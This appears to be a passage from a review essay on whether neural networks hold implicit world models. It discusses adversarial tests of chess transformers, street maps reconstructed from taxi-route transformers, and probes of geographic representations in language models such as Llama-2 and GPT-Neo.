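### An opponent that looks for illegal replies

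Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters. They used three sets of random legal games and three sets of games by people or chess engines. They trained some networks to predict the next token and others to spread probability evenly over all legal continuations. For half of the networks, they also trained a linear board probe jointly with the network, so that training shaped the activations to make the board readable.

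On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest datasets made between 99.75% and 99.98% legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity set a stricter standard, which they call soundness. If W(s) is the set of legal moves after a sequence s, and m(s) is the network's choice, the network is sound when

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal sequence s after which W(s) is not empty.

A single illegal reply disproves a network's soundness. To provoke one, a program played white against each network from 1,000 openings, making only legal moves. In the strongest attack, it chose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. In another, it chose the move that maximized the board probe's error.

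The table gives the share of games in which each attack succeeded against two networks trained to predict the next token. Random-10M learned from 10 million random games and Lichess-16M from 16 million human games.

| How white chooses its moves | Random-10M | Lichess-16M |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an illegal reply most probable | 97.2% | 38–39% |
| Maximises the probe's error | 54.1% | About 6% |
| Plays the legal move the network finds least likely | 51.6% | About 7% |
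| Plays at random | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| Plays the legal move the network finds most likely | 17.2% | 28.7% |

None of the 24 networks was sound. Lichess-16M seems much more reliable than Random-10M partly because the openings were familiar. When Balogh and Jelasity started the games with 20 random moves, the strongest attack succeeded in 66.7% of them, rising to 86.4% with 60 random moves.

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, found a similar weakness in tracking the position itself. They trained networks to output the exact position after every move. On human games, performance largely stopped improving at about 18 million parameters. On random legal games of the same length, the types of network still performed differently at about 40 million parameters. A network that is accurate on human games can therefore still make errors in its internal board, as well as in its choice of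 moves.

A transformer in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reached almost perfect legal-move accuracy even on unfamiliar boards. This doesn't conflict with Balogh and Jelasity's result, because a network can have very high average accuracy and still fail against an opponent that searches for the positions it gets wrong.

The success rates also count a different kind of mistake, in which the network predicts that the game is over when it isn't. When white played the moves that Lichess-16M found most likely, 21.2% of games ended this way and only 3.0% ended with an illegal move. About 70% of the human games in the training data stopped early, for example because a player resigned. A network with a perfect internal board could therefore still predict an early end because it had learned to predict when people resign.

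### Was the move legal on the decoded board?

Suppose Black has a king on e8 and a knight on e7, and White has a king on g1 and a rook on e1, with no pieces between the rook and the knight. The knight can't move because this would expose the king to the rook. If the network plays the knight to c6, it may be representing the rook on the wrong square, such as d1, where the move would be legal. But if the decoded board correctly shows the rook on e1, the move is illegal on that board too, so the decoded board doesn't explain the mistake.

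Balogh and Jelasity applied this test to the attack that maximised the probe's error. If wrong boards cause illegal moves, this attack should produce many moves that are legal on the decoded board. The share of such moves was 14.4% for Random-10M, 19.3% for Lichess-16M, and 2.3% for the version of Lichess-16M with a jointly trained probe.

The caption of their table describes these figures as the share of illegal moves that are legal on the decoded board, and this report follows the caption. In the running text, they describe the same figures as the share that are also illegal on the decoded board. Only the caption fits their conclusion that the attack did not usually succeed by misleading the probe. The caption is also more plausible, because the joint probe read almost every square correctly on test games. It would be strange if 97.7% of the illegal moves were legal on its board, as the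 running text implies.

The Lichess shares are based on very few games. The attack succeeded in about 57 of 1,000 games against Lichess-16M, so 19.3% is about 11 games. With the joint probe, it succeeded in 43 or 44 games, so 2.3% is one game.

The 14.4% for Random-10M has a more serious problem because it appears to be a share of all 541 games in which the attack succeeded. Balogh and Jelasity attribute 382 of these to false endings and only 134 to illegal moves. No whole number out of 134 gives 14.4%, but 78 out of 541 does. If none of the false endings counted as legal on the decoded board, 78 of the 134 illegal moves, or 58%, were legal there. The same calculation gives between 49% and 58% for all six networks that learned from random games and had a separately trained probe.

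This would make wrong boards a possible cause of about half of these networks' illegal moves. But the separate probe for Random-10M got about three squares per board wrong even in ordinary games, and it was less accurate under the attack. As with Othello-GPT, researchers would need to compare the 58% with the share for equally wrong boards.

The networks trained with joint probes provide better evidence that a model can play illegal moves despite a correct board. For the joint version of Random-10M, the recalculated share is 19%, so about four-fifths of its illegal moves were also illegal on the decoded board. Joint training hardly improved its play. The strongest attack succeeded in 97.6% of games, compared with 97.2% without the joint probe.

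### Two outputs from the last layer

The probe and the network's move predictor both read the activations of the last layer. For each of them, Balogh and Jelasity calculated a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activations increases the error fastest. They then measured the angle between the two gradients with the cosine distance,

d = 1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|),

which is 0 if the gradients point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The average distance was between 0.966 and 1.000 for every network. The small change that most damages the decoded board therefore has almost no effect on the error in the next move, and vice versa.

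Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the two outputs rely on independent parts of the activations. This is a reasonable conclusion about the last layer, although we should expect right angles by default. In 768 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.04.

The result is consistent with the network sometimes using the board. Karvonen took the smaller, eight-layer network, edited its representation of the board one layer at a time, and measured how many of its moves were legal on the altered board.

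| Layer edited | Legal moves on the altered board |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Editing the last layer had almost no effect, even though the network clearly used the board in earlier layers. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a network that had learned two versions of Othello with the same rules but different names for the squares. Rotating the activations turned predictions for one version into almost perfect predictions for the other, but only when done before the last layer. By the last layer, the network has already done most of the computation that selects a move.

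The failure of joint training is harder to explain this way, because a board that is easy to read at the last layer must have come from earlier layers. But the network could make the board readable to the probe by computing it late, or in activations that the move predictor does not use. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) instead trained language models to predict the position after a move and to find legal moves, as well as to choose the best move. They had modest success; for one model, the share of best moves rose from 20.6% to 22.6%. These models gave all their answers as text through the same output, which may make it harder to keep the tasks separate. However, the study measured move quality, not resistance to attack.

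### Which mistakes point to a wrong board?

Balogh and Jelasity sorted the networks' mistakes into seven types.

| Mistake | Does it suggest a wrong board? |
|---|---|
| Moving from an empty square | Yes |
| Moving an opponent's piece | Yes, or the wrong player's turn |
| Choosing a piece that cannot move | Possibly |
| Moving a piece in an impossible direction | Possibly |
| Breaking another rule, such as jumping over a piece or castling illegally | Possibly |
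| Writing something that is not a move, such as "e8q" | No |
| Predicting the end of the game too early | Possibly |

They say only the first two types clearly come from a wrong understanding of the board. The most common types, choosing a piece that cannot move and breaking another rule, are both ambiguous. The knight on e7 is an example of a piece that cannot move. The network could represent the rook on the wrong square, or it could represent every piece correctly but fail to detect that the knight is shielding its king.

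The strongest attack produced more of these complicated errors than the others did. The networks may represent the position correctly but apply the rules badly when it is unusual, or they may represent one important piece on the wrong square. Researchers still have to decode the board for each error to tell which happened.

Whether a move is legal can depend on the game's history as well as the current arrangement of pieces. For example, a player can't castle after moving the king, even if the king has since returned to its original square. Walker and Lyons's networks must output 64 labels for the squares and 11 for facts such as castling rights and whose turn it is. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the 64 squares. If a network castles illegally, all 64 readings could be correct while its representation of castling rights is wrong. This would still be misrepresentation, but of something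 the probes didn't measure.

Invalid moves can also have causes unrelated to any internal board. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) let chatbots request the current board and a list of legal moves before each turn. Chatbots lost if they repeatedly chose invalid actions or took too long to move, and those without special training in reasoning lost an average of 71.9% of their games in these ways. Because they could look up the position instead of tracking it, many of these losses must have come from failures to follow instructions.

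### Faulty use or unused information?

On an exploitation account, faulty use of a correct internal board can explain the knight move to c6 only if some part of the network reads that board, as a routine read the table in Cummins's chess program. If no part does, the decodable board is leftover information, and the network has no representation of the position to misuse.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a clear case of unused information. Probes perfectly distinguished legal boards from boards that normal play could never reach, partly because the two kinds differ in simple counts. The models still proposed moves on the impossible boards. They had never been trained to report such boards, and the paper treats this behaviour as expected. The models were not misusing a representation of illegality, because nothing in them had the function of detecting impossible boards.

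By contrast, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found strong evidence of faulty use in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela receives the position as input and chooses only among legal moves, so it can play bad moves but not illegal ones. The researchers collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. In these puzzles, the network still represented later moves of the solution. Interventions showed that these representations made the correct first move more likely, but a preference for safer play in later layers outweighed them. When the researchers steered the network away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

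This evidence establishes both parts of the diagnosis, because Leela's representation of the solution was accurate and influenced its choice of move. Balogh and Jelasity have some evidence that their network represents the board accurately, but they did not edit that representation to test whether the network uses it. Karvonen showed that a chess network uses its representation of the board but did not examine what happens when it plays an illegal move. The two studies also used different networks, although both networks were trained on human games from Lichess.

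A defender of the faulty-use diagnosis can reply that the network may use its board on other occasions. An exploitation account requires that reliance on the board explain the network's success in general, but it doesn't have to explain every move. In ordinary games, 99.85% of Lichess-16M's moves are legal, which would be hard to achieve without some way of tracking the pieces.

A network's rare use of a component can also be hard to detect. Chawla and colleagues trained a network on two games with slightly different rules for flipping discs, and found a small group of components that helped it tell the games apart. Disabling them reduced the total probability of legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game more than a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. Averaging over ordinary positions would have made these components seem much less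 important than they were.

This reply needs testing, since otherwise we could defend any unused information by imagining a case where it might matter. High accuracy doesn't settle the question, because a network could use many local rules or a second encoding of the board that the probe misses.

The networks with joint probes are a special case because training rewarded them for reporting the board as well as for predicting moves. On an exploitation account, activations that made the reports accurate can therefore represent the board even if the move predictor ignores them. In that case, the network would use the representation only to report the board, and an illegal move would not be a faulty use of it unless the representation also had the function of guiding moves.

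### An experiment to decide between them

Researchers could settle the question by editing the board representation in Balogh and Jelasity's networks. They would first collect illegal moves, leaving out false endings, and decode the position at every layer. They would keep the cases where the relevant pieces, the player to move and any castling rights were decoded correctly from the middle layers onward.

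Researchers would then need to test whether the network uses this board in ordinary positions. If the rook is on d1 and the network considers moving the knight from e7, they could edit the activations to put the rook on e1, where it would pin the knight. The probability of all the knight's moves should fall, while an equally large edit to an irrelevant square should have little effect. Lee and colleagues used a suitable design in Othello-GPT. They edited the board at every layer, used only edits that produced a possible board with a different set of legal moves, and counted a move as predicted if its probability was above 1%.

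If no reasonably sized edit at any layer changed the network's moves, even in positions chosen to make the board matter, the decoded board would be unused information. If the edits worked in ordinary positions, researchers could return to the game in which the network illegally played the knight to c6. Removing the rook from the internal board should make that move more likely, but the result would support faulty use either way. If the move became more likely, the network was taking the rook into account and something else outweighed it, as in Leela. If the edit had no effect, the network was ignoring the rook in this position, although it used such information elsewhere.

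The illegal move could still come from a wrong board that the network corrects too late. An early layer might represent the rook on d1, which would lead the network to favour the knight move. If a later layer then corrected the rook's position, a probe at the last layer would decode the right board. To test this, researchers could edit the early layer to represent the rook on e1 and see whether the network still plays the knight move.

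## The street map implied by a model of New York taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, then drew the street map implied by the routes the networks generated. The map contained impossible streets. This method starts from a network's outputs, whereas the chess studies decoded a board from a network's activations and compared it with the network's moves.

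### Routes through Manhattan

Records of New York taxi rides from early 2014 show where each ride began and ended, but not the turns in between. Vafa and colleagues therefore computed routes on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each direction of a two-way street separately. They trained one network on 2.9 million shortest routes and another on 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, computed after lengthening streets at random to imitate traffic. They trained a third on 91 million random walks. Each route lists the origin, the destination and a series of turns in eight compass directions, so the network must infer which intersection the taxi has reached.

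All three networks appeared to have learned the city's street map. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal turns. For origins and destinations that had not been paired in training, 96–99% of their complete routes were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-route network were the shortest possible. Linear probes decoded the current intersection with 91%, 92% and 99% accuracy, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

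### Two tests on eight corners

A legal turn is weak evidence that a network knows where it is, because many corners allow the same turns. Two-way streets join the neighbouring corners of this small grid:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

A taxi can go west, east or south from both corner 2 and corner 3. A network that confused the two corners would always predict a legal next turn. Its mistake would show only on later turns, since going east twice is legal from corner 2 but not from corner 3.

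Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. They count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1%.

The compression test checks whether the network treats routes to the same corner alike. For example, "east, south" and "south, east" both lead from corner 1 to corner 6. The test samples 30 continuations after the first route and checks whether the network also accepts them after the second, with the same destination. A pair fails if the network rejects any turn, and the score is the share of pairs that pass.

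The distinction test measures whether the network tells apart routes that end at different corners. From corner 1, "east" ends at 2 and "east, east" ends at 3. Among continuations of up to three turns, the shortest ones that are legal from 2 but not from 3 are EE, ESE and SEE. Suppose the network accepts EE and SEE only after the first route, but accepts ESE after both. It has found two of the three true differences, so its recall is 2/3. If it also accepts WS only after the first route, although WS is legal from both corners, then two of the three differences it draws are correct, so its precision is also 2/3.

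Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to Li and colleagues' two Othello networks, using openings that led to the same board or to different boards.

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, noisy shortest routes | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
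| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The Othello network trained on random games did almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games treated almost all pairs of openings that led to the same board as different. The championship network may track the board badly, or it may predict different moves from the same board because it imitates players, whose openings may carry information about how they will continue. The shortest-route taxi network's low recall may also have another explanation. Its training discourages legal turns that lead away from the destination, so it may reject such a turn at both corners being compared even if it encodes the streets.

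That explanation doesn't apply to the random-walk network, but its compression score of 0.50 could come from rare disagreements rather than from confusing half the corners. Thirty continuations of 60 turns contain 1,800 turns, so if disagreements occurred independently, one in about 2,600 turns would be enough to fail half of the pairs. The score also depends on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 1% to 10% lowers this network's compression to 0.16. Lowering it to one in a million raises compression to 0.99 but reduces recall to 0.11.

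### Drawing the streets

To draw the map, Vafa and colleagues sampled 6,400 routes between random origins and destinations from the random-walk network. Their program starts with the real intersections and no streets. It follows each route and adds real streets where it can. If a turn is illegal, it adds a false street in that direction, ending at whichever nearby intersection lets the rest of the route continue longest. In the main version, each intersection has at most four outgoing streets, and no street is longer than half a mile.

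Suppose a network has to get from corner 1 to corner 5 and outputs E, N, E, S, W, W, W. The first turn leads to corner 2, where no street goes north. The five turns after N can all be followed legally only by starting from corner 3, so the program draws a street that leaves corner 2 heading north and ends at corner 3, which lies to the east.

The map of Manhattan had many streets like this. One was labelled northwest but ran east, and others would need flyovers. The program also failed to fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes onto the map. Only about a fifth of the routes were invalid, so several hundred valid ones seem to have failed because false streets had already used up the exits at some intersections. The map therefore depends partly on the program's settings, although every setting that Vafa and colleagues tried produced false streets.

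The researchers also tested whether the network could have learned an accurate map and just made occasional mistakes. They took valid routes, changed one turn in about the same proportion of them as the network got wrong, and reconstructed a map from the results. This map was much closer to the real one than the network's was.

This control accounts for isolated wrong turns, but not for a network that misrepresents the taxi's location. Suppose the network in the example has a perfect internal map of the eight corners, but at corner 2 it represents the taxi as being at 7. From 7, the turns N, E, S, W, W, W follow real streets to the destination. The output and the false street are the same as before. If the represented location had been ten blocks from the true one, the program would have needed a much longer false street to join the two parts of the route. Changing one turn in a valid route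 causes less damage, because the rest of the route still fits the streets from the next corner.

### Detours

In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination within 100 turns. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Turns replaced | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
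|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The average shortest route has 38 turns, so at a rate of 1% only about a third of routes would contain any detour. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that one detour usually made a route invalid. The random-walk network was much more robust, but only 51% of its routes were valid when the researchers replaced 75% of turns with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. As in chess, inputs chosen to cause errors reveal more of them than random inputs do. In Othello, replacing 10% of moves at random left 97% of games valid for the network trained on random games and 5% for the network trained on championship games.

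Vafa and colleagues attribute this fragility to incoherent world models. Training only on shortest routes could also contribute, because those routes include no examples of a taxi recovering from a wrong turn.

### A bad map, no map, or a lost driver?

Vafa and colleagues define success by outputs, so a network has recovered the map if it accepts all legal routes and no others. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) finds a different idea in much of the work on sequence models, that a world model involves a simple mapping from the network's internal state to the state of the world. A map drawn from outputs doesn't provide such a mapping. The program that draws the map would also draw one for a network that had memorised turns or chose them at random, so the drawing doesn't identify anything inside the network that could misrepresent Manhattan.

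The probes come closer to showing a street map, because they detected information about the taxi's current intersection in the model's activations. But a model could represent each intersection the taxi reaches without representing which streets connect them.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, also looked inside the same networks for representations of the streets and for evidence that the networks use them. In the random-walk network, they found a direction in the activations for almost every intersection. When the taxi was one turn from its destination, they edited the activations to place it at another intersection that was also one turn away. The network then chose the correct turn for the new intersection in 93% of cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% with edits based on random intersections.

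That result alone would also fit a network that stores separate instructions for each intersection. There is stronger evidence that the network represents how streets connect. Using activations from ordinary rides, probes identified the intersection that each legal turn would lead to with 89% accuracy, at intersections held back from training. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the activation direction for one intersection and then gave the network a turn, the direction for the correct next intersection grew more than any other in 77% of cases. Erasing information about the taxi's earlier positions reduced the accuracy of decoding its current position from 99.8% to 14.8%, while erasing information about earlier turns had little effect. The network therefore seems to work out each position from previous ones, which requires using the connections between streets.

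This satisfies the exploitation condition for street connections, but not yet for distances. Latitude and longitude are also easy to decode from the intersection directions, but Beckmann and colleagues did not test whether the network uses them.

The network's routes implied impossible streets because its directions for different intersections overlap. Most of the variation among 4,516 of these directions fits into 244 dimensions. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, activity along other directions can make the network predict turns that are legal at another intersection but not at the current one. This happens mostly late in a ride when the destination is still far away. Such situations made up 0.1% of situations in the training data and 5.4% on routes between random pairs of intersections, but they accounted for 57% of the illegal turns on those routes. Strengthening the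 signal for the correct intersection after each turn raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

Beckmann and colleagues also re-examined the compression test. In 146 pairs of routes, the network's activations indicated the correct shared corner at the end of both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, so the test was mostly detecting problems later in the ride.

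The random-walk network is best described as having an accurate street map but sometimes misrepresenting the taxi's position on it. This fits Kiefer and Hohwy's distinction between a wrong map and a driver who is mistaken about their own location. In about a quarter of the illegal turns, the most active intersection was a single wrong one, represented by a direction similar to the correct one's. The network could have avoided this error, because it also has a direction for the correct intersection. In another quarter, the correct intersection was the most active, but weaker activity for others still promoted illegal turns. In a further 29%, the signal was so corrupted that removing the strongest wrong intersection helped only a little. These cases may be closer to failing to represent any position than to representing a false one.

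Beckmann and colleagues reliably identified 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk network, but with the same method they identified only 13% in the network trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained on noisy shortest routes. Their street probes were correct only 24% and 12% of the time in these two networks. A linear probe could still decode the shortest-route network's position with 92% accuracy, close to the original result, but editing along the probe's directions produced the expected turn in only about a fifth of cases. Both networks do use an internal compass that points towards the destination. They may have fragments of a map, or a map in a form that these probes miss, but the evidence favours the view that they lack any representation of much of the street layout.

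MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) reported that the model in Vafa and colleagues' study gave good directions without an accurate internal map. That description now looks roughly right for the shortest-route networks but wrong for the random-walk network, whose routes produced the best-known drawing. The drawings could not show this difference because false streets appeared in them for all three networks.

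A network's map can also have fewer false streets without the network encoding the city better. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained smaller networks on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one, in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025). One of these networks also learned to predict its own next internal state, and its map had few false streets, most of them local. Beckmann and colleagues found that the smaller networks encoded the city about as well as the large one but lost track of their position less often.

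### Mirror-image places

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, also found that a network's training affects whether it forms a map. They gave networks walks through 4-by-4 grids whose 16 places had new random names each time, so a network had to learn each layout from the walk. In one network, which learned to continue random walks, the main directions of variation in the activations lined up with the grid's two axes by the seventh of 12 layers. When the researchers erased the earlier direction words before the eighth layer or a later one, the network could still complete loops of 4 to 12 steps perfectly, so by then it no longer needed those words.

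Another network received a walk that visited every place once and learned to output the shortest path between two of them. In plots of its activations, places that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid had almost the same position. (The pairs named in the paper would be mirror images on a 3-by-3 grid, not on the 4-by-4 grid in the caption, so it is unclear exactly which places merged.)

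Suppose a network gave corners 2 and 6 of the street grid, which are both in the second column, the same activation vector. If the vector's function is to represent the exact corner, the network makes a forced error whenever the taxi is at either one, because no vector stands for 2 alone or for 6 alone. If its function is only to represent the column, the vector is accurate at both corners, and the row is a case of absent representation. Which diagnosis is right depends on whether training gave the network's vectors the function of tracking rows.

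Shortest-path training rewards a network for tracking rows. For example, the route from 2 to 5 includes a turn south, while the route from 6 to 5 only goes west. If the network had only the merged vectors to use, it would often make mistakes. Yet Baumgartner and colleagues' network scored 100% on familiar grids, the task it was trained for, so it must have had other information about which row it was in. This information most likely came from the direction words in the walk, because erasing them reduced the network's accuracy at every layer. The plots also show only the largest differences among the activations, so smaller differences between mirror-image places may have remained.

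The network did fail on larger grids, where it found only 3.6% of the straight paths from one edge to the other. This could be forced error, since a path of four steps in one direction is impossible on a 4-by-4 grid and the network may have had no way to represent one. But it also scored 0% whenever it received a walk of unfamiliar length, so the grid's size may not have been the cause. If merging caused the failures, many of the wrong paths should be correct paths with north and south swapped. Baumgartner and colleagues do not report whether they were.

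A network trained to predict the next step can represent places separately even when their next-step probabilities are the same. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), obstacles gave three squares identical next-step probabilities, although the longer paths from them differed. Transformers still represented the three squares differently just after the first attention stage, while later layers depended more on next-step probabilities. Similarly, the last layers of Baumgartner and colleagues' random-walk network grouped places by the moves available there, a tendency that some of the researchers behind the taxi study also found in other networks in 2025. A researcher who examined only the last layers might conclude that a network had merged places that its earlier layers kept separate.

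Merging can also put a false street into the network itself. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a very small model on two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. When the model was trained to predict only the next place, it learned only the connections in those routes. When it also had to predict the place after that, it strengthened a connection from A to D that appeared in neither route, because C and D both lead to E. Unlike the false streets in the map drawn from the taxi routes, this connection can be traced to a specific weight in the network, the one that links A to D.

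## Misplaced cities in language models

The taxi networks learned Manhattan from lists of turns, whereas language models learn geography from ordinary writing, which seldom gives coordinates. Researchers can still decode a rough map of the world from the models' activations, but some places are in the wrong position on it. The models also answer some geography questions incorrectly, but a wrong position on the decoded map is not necessarily the cause.

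### A world map in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, probed Llama-2, a family of models from Meta with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They collected the names of places in the whole world, the United States and New York City, from the Caspian Sea to the Borden Avenue Bridge. They ran each name through the model and recorded the activation vector at the name's last token. They then fitted a linear probe for latitude and longitude by choosing the weights W that minimise

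‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

Each row of A is a place's activation vector, the matching row of Y holds its true coordinates, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights.

The table gives the 70-billion-parameter model's results on places the researchers held back. R² is the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the predictions account for. A place's proximity error is the fraction of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. A perfect map has an error of 0, and random guessing gives 0.5. For the last column, Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country, state or borough out of the probe's training data and tested the probe on it.

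| Places | Number | R² | Proximity error | Proximity error, whole region left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |

The map of New York was poor, as the researchers expected, because most of the places are obscure. On the world map, nonlinear probes reached an R² of 0.926, little better than linear probes.

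A high R² does not prove that the model has a map. If the activations recorded only which country each place is in, a probe could learn where the countries are from its training data and put every French town in the middle of France. Its predictions would fit well, but the geography would be in the probe and not in the model. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. A probe that relied on separate labels for each country could not locate the missing ones, yet the error rose only to 0.164.

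The probe placed the left-out countries in roughly the right direction from the average of the training places, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the probe reads spatial features the model has learned, but has to memorise how to convert them into latitude and longitude. If so, much of this misplacement is probe error. They call the evidence weak because the model might instead use a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that cross national borders. For example, a feature for "on the Mediterranean" would help a probe put an unseen country in about the right region even if the model had no finer map.

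Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for signs that the model uses the information. Some individual neurons in Llama-2 respond strongly to a place's location. When they switched off one of these neurons in the smallest model, the probability of "Europe" fell by a factor of about seven after a phrase about Mount Etna being one of the tallest active volcanoes there. Switching off another neuron had its largest effects mostly on descriptions of climate. But they listed only the ten passages where each change worsened the model's predictions most, and a neuron can affect how the model names continents or climates without being part of a map.

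### Why some regions come out worse

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, used the same world dataset to probe many more models, including some very small ones. Larger models gave more accurate maps on every continent, but they were also more geographically biased, meaning that their errors were more unequal.

Godey and colleagues measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. In its usual form, it is the average difference between two regions' errors divided by twice the average error. Suppose the errors for two continents are 30 and 60 in a small model, and 10 and 30 in a large one. Both errors are smaller in the large model, and the gap between them narrows from 30 to 20. But the larger error is now three times the smaller one instead of twice, so the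 Gini coefficient rises from 0.17 to 0.25. A model can therefore be "more biased" even if it maps every region better, because the best-mapped regions improved proportionally more.

The error tended to be larger for places further south. It tended to be smaller for places in countries whose names appeared often in a sample of the training text, although this correlation was mild and, for the smallest model, not statistically significant. A place's population made no clear difference. People write far more about some places than others, so a model has more text to learn from for some regions.

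However, some of the inequality could come from the probe. The dataset contains places with popular articles on English Wikipedia, so it covers English-speaking countries more densely. A probe that minimises its total error will fit the regions with the most examples best. Gurnee and Tegmark had already shown that leaving a country out of the probe's training displaces it on the map, and a country with very few examples might also be displaced, though less. Researchers could test this by training the probe on equal numbers of places from each country.

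Newer models still perform unevenly across regions, though the recent evidence comes mostly from their outputs. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) tested models that choose among fixed labels, including a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. On everyday photos, the models with downloadable weights were more accurate than specialised image classifiers, but their errors were more concentrated in particular regions. This resembles the pattern Godey and colleagues found, although a model can mislabel photos without having an inaccurate internal map.

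*GPSBench* (2026) asked 14 models to name the place at given coordinates. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, naming the right country 96.5% of the time, the right province 72.9% and the right city 23.0%. GPT-5.1 scored 81.1%, 61.2% and 12.9%. A map accurate only to within a few hundred kilometres would produce this pattern, but so would having far more cities than countries to choose from. Adding random noise to the coordinates changed accuracy little, and *GPSBench* takes this as evidence that the models had not just memorised strings of digits. But small changes usually leave the first digits the same, so a model that associates "35, 139" with Japan would also pass this test.

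Errors in the coordinates a model writes can also be very consistent. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) reports that GPT-4o repeatedly placed one landmark in Innsbruck about 316 metres too far north, while its answers varied by less than 20 metres in either direction. Without access to the model's activations, we can't tell whether these answers came from an internal map or from a remembered pair of numbers.

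### Moving a city inside the model

Gurnee and Tegmark had mainly shown that locations can be decoded. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested whether models use them. They studied two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion).

Chen and colleagues first improved the probe by training it on distance over the globe. Longitude jumps from 180° to −180° in the Pacific, where Fiji has islands on both sides of the line. A probe trained in the usual way treats neighbouring islands there as if they were at opposite ends of the Earth, so it will misplace some of them even if their activations are almost identical. With the new probes, the decoded countries matched the real ones more closely. Their nonlinear probes were also clearly more accurate than their linear ones, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark's were not.

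In the main experiment, the researchers had GPT-Neo complete sentences such as "Paris is located in the country of". They changed the city's activations at the twelfth layer in 80 small steps. Each step moved the location decoded by the probe closer to the true one in one version, and further from it in the other.

| Change in | Pushed towards the true location | Pushed away from it |
|---|---|---|
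| Share of answers naming the right country | +0.0018 | −0.4959 |
| Share with the right country in the top five | +0.0035 | −0.6984 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already doing about as well as it could, so better location information could help only a little. But pushing away brought both shares down almost to zero, so the model must have started with only about half of its answers right. If wrong locations had caused the mistakes, correcting the locations should have fixed many of them, but it fixed only about four in every thousand. Either most of GPT-Neo's mistakes about countries had another cause, or the probe was not reading the location that the model uses.

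The large drop is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each step shrinks or enlarges the probe's error by 10%, 80 steps towards the true location reduce an error of 500 km to about 100 metres, while 80 steps away from it increase the error to about a million kilometres. The real figures depend on the probe and the size of the steps. But a push towards a target ends when it reaches the target, while a push away can continue until the activations are unlike any that the model normally produces, which might ruin its answers on any subject.

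Another of their experiments partly addresses this worry. They trained a separate classifier to predict a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer, then changed the activations at an earlier layer. Accuracy rose steadily when they pushed cities towards their true locations and fell when they pushed them away, but random noise had no effect. They also pushed Tokyo towards a real location, that of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, as we would expect if the location mattered, though Japan still had the highest score.

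Location therefore seems to have some influence on the country the classifier picks, but something else can outweigh it. The obvious candidate is a direct association between "Tokyo" and "Japan", which a model could learn without representing where either is.

### The world, the text or what people believe

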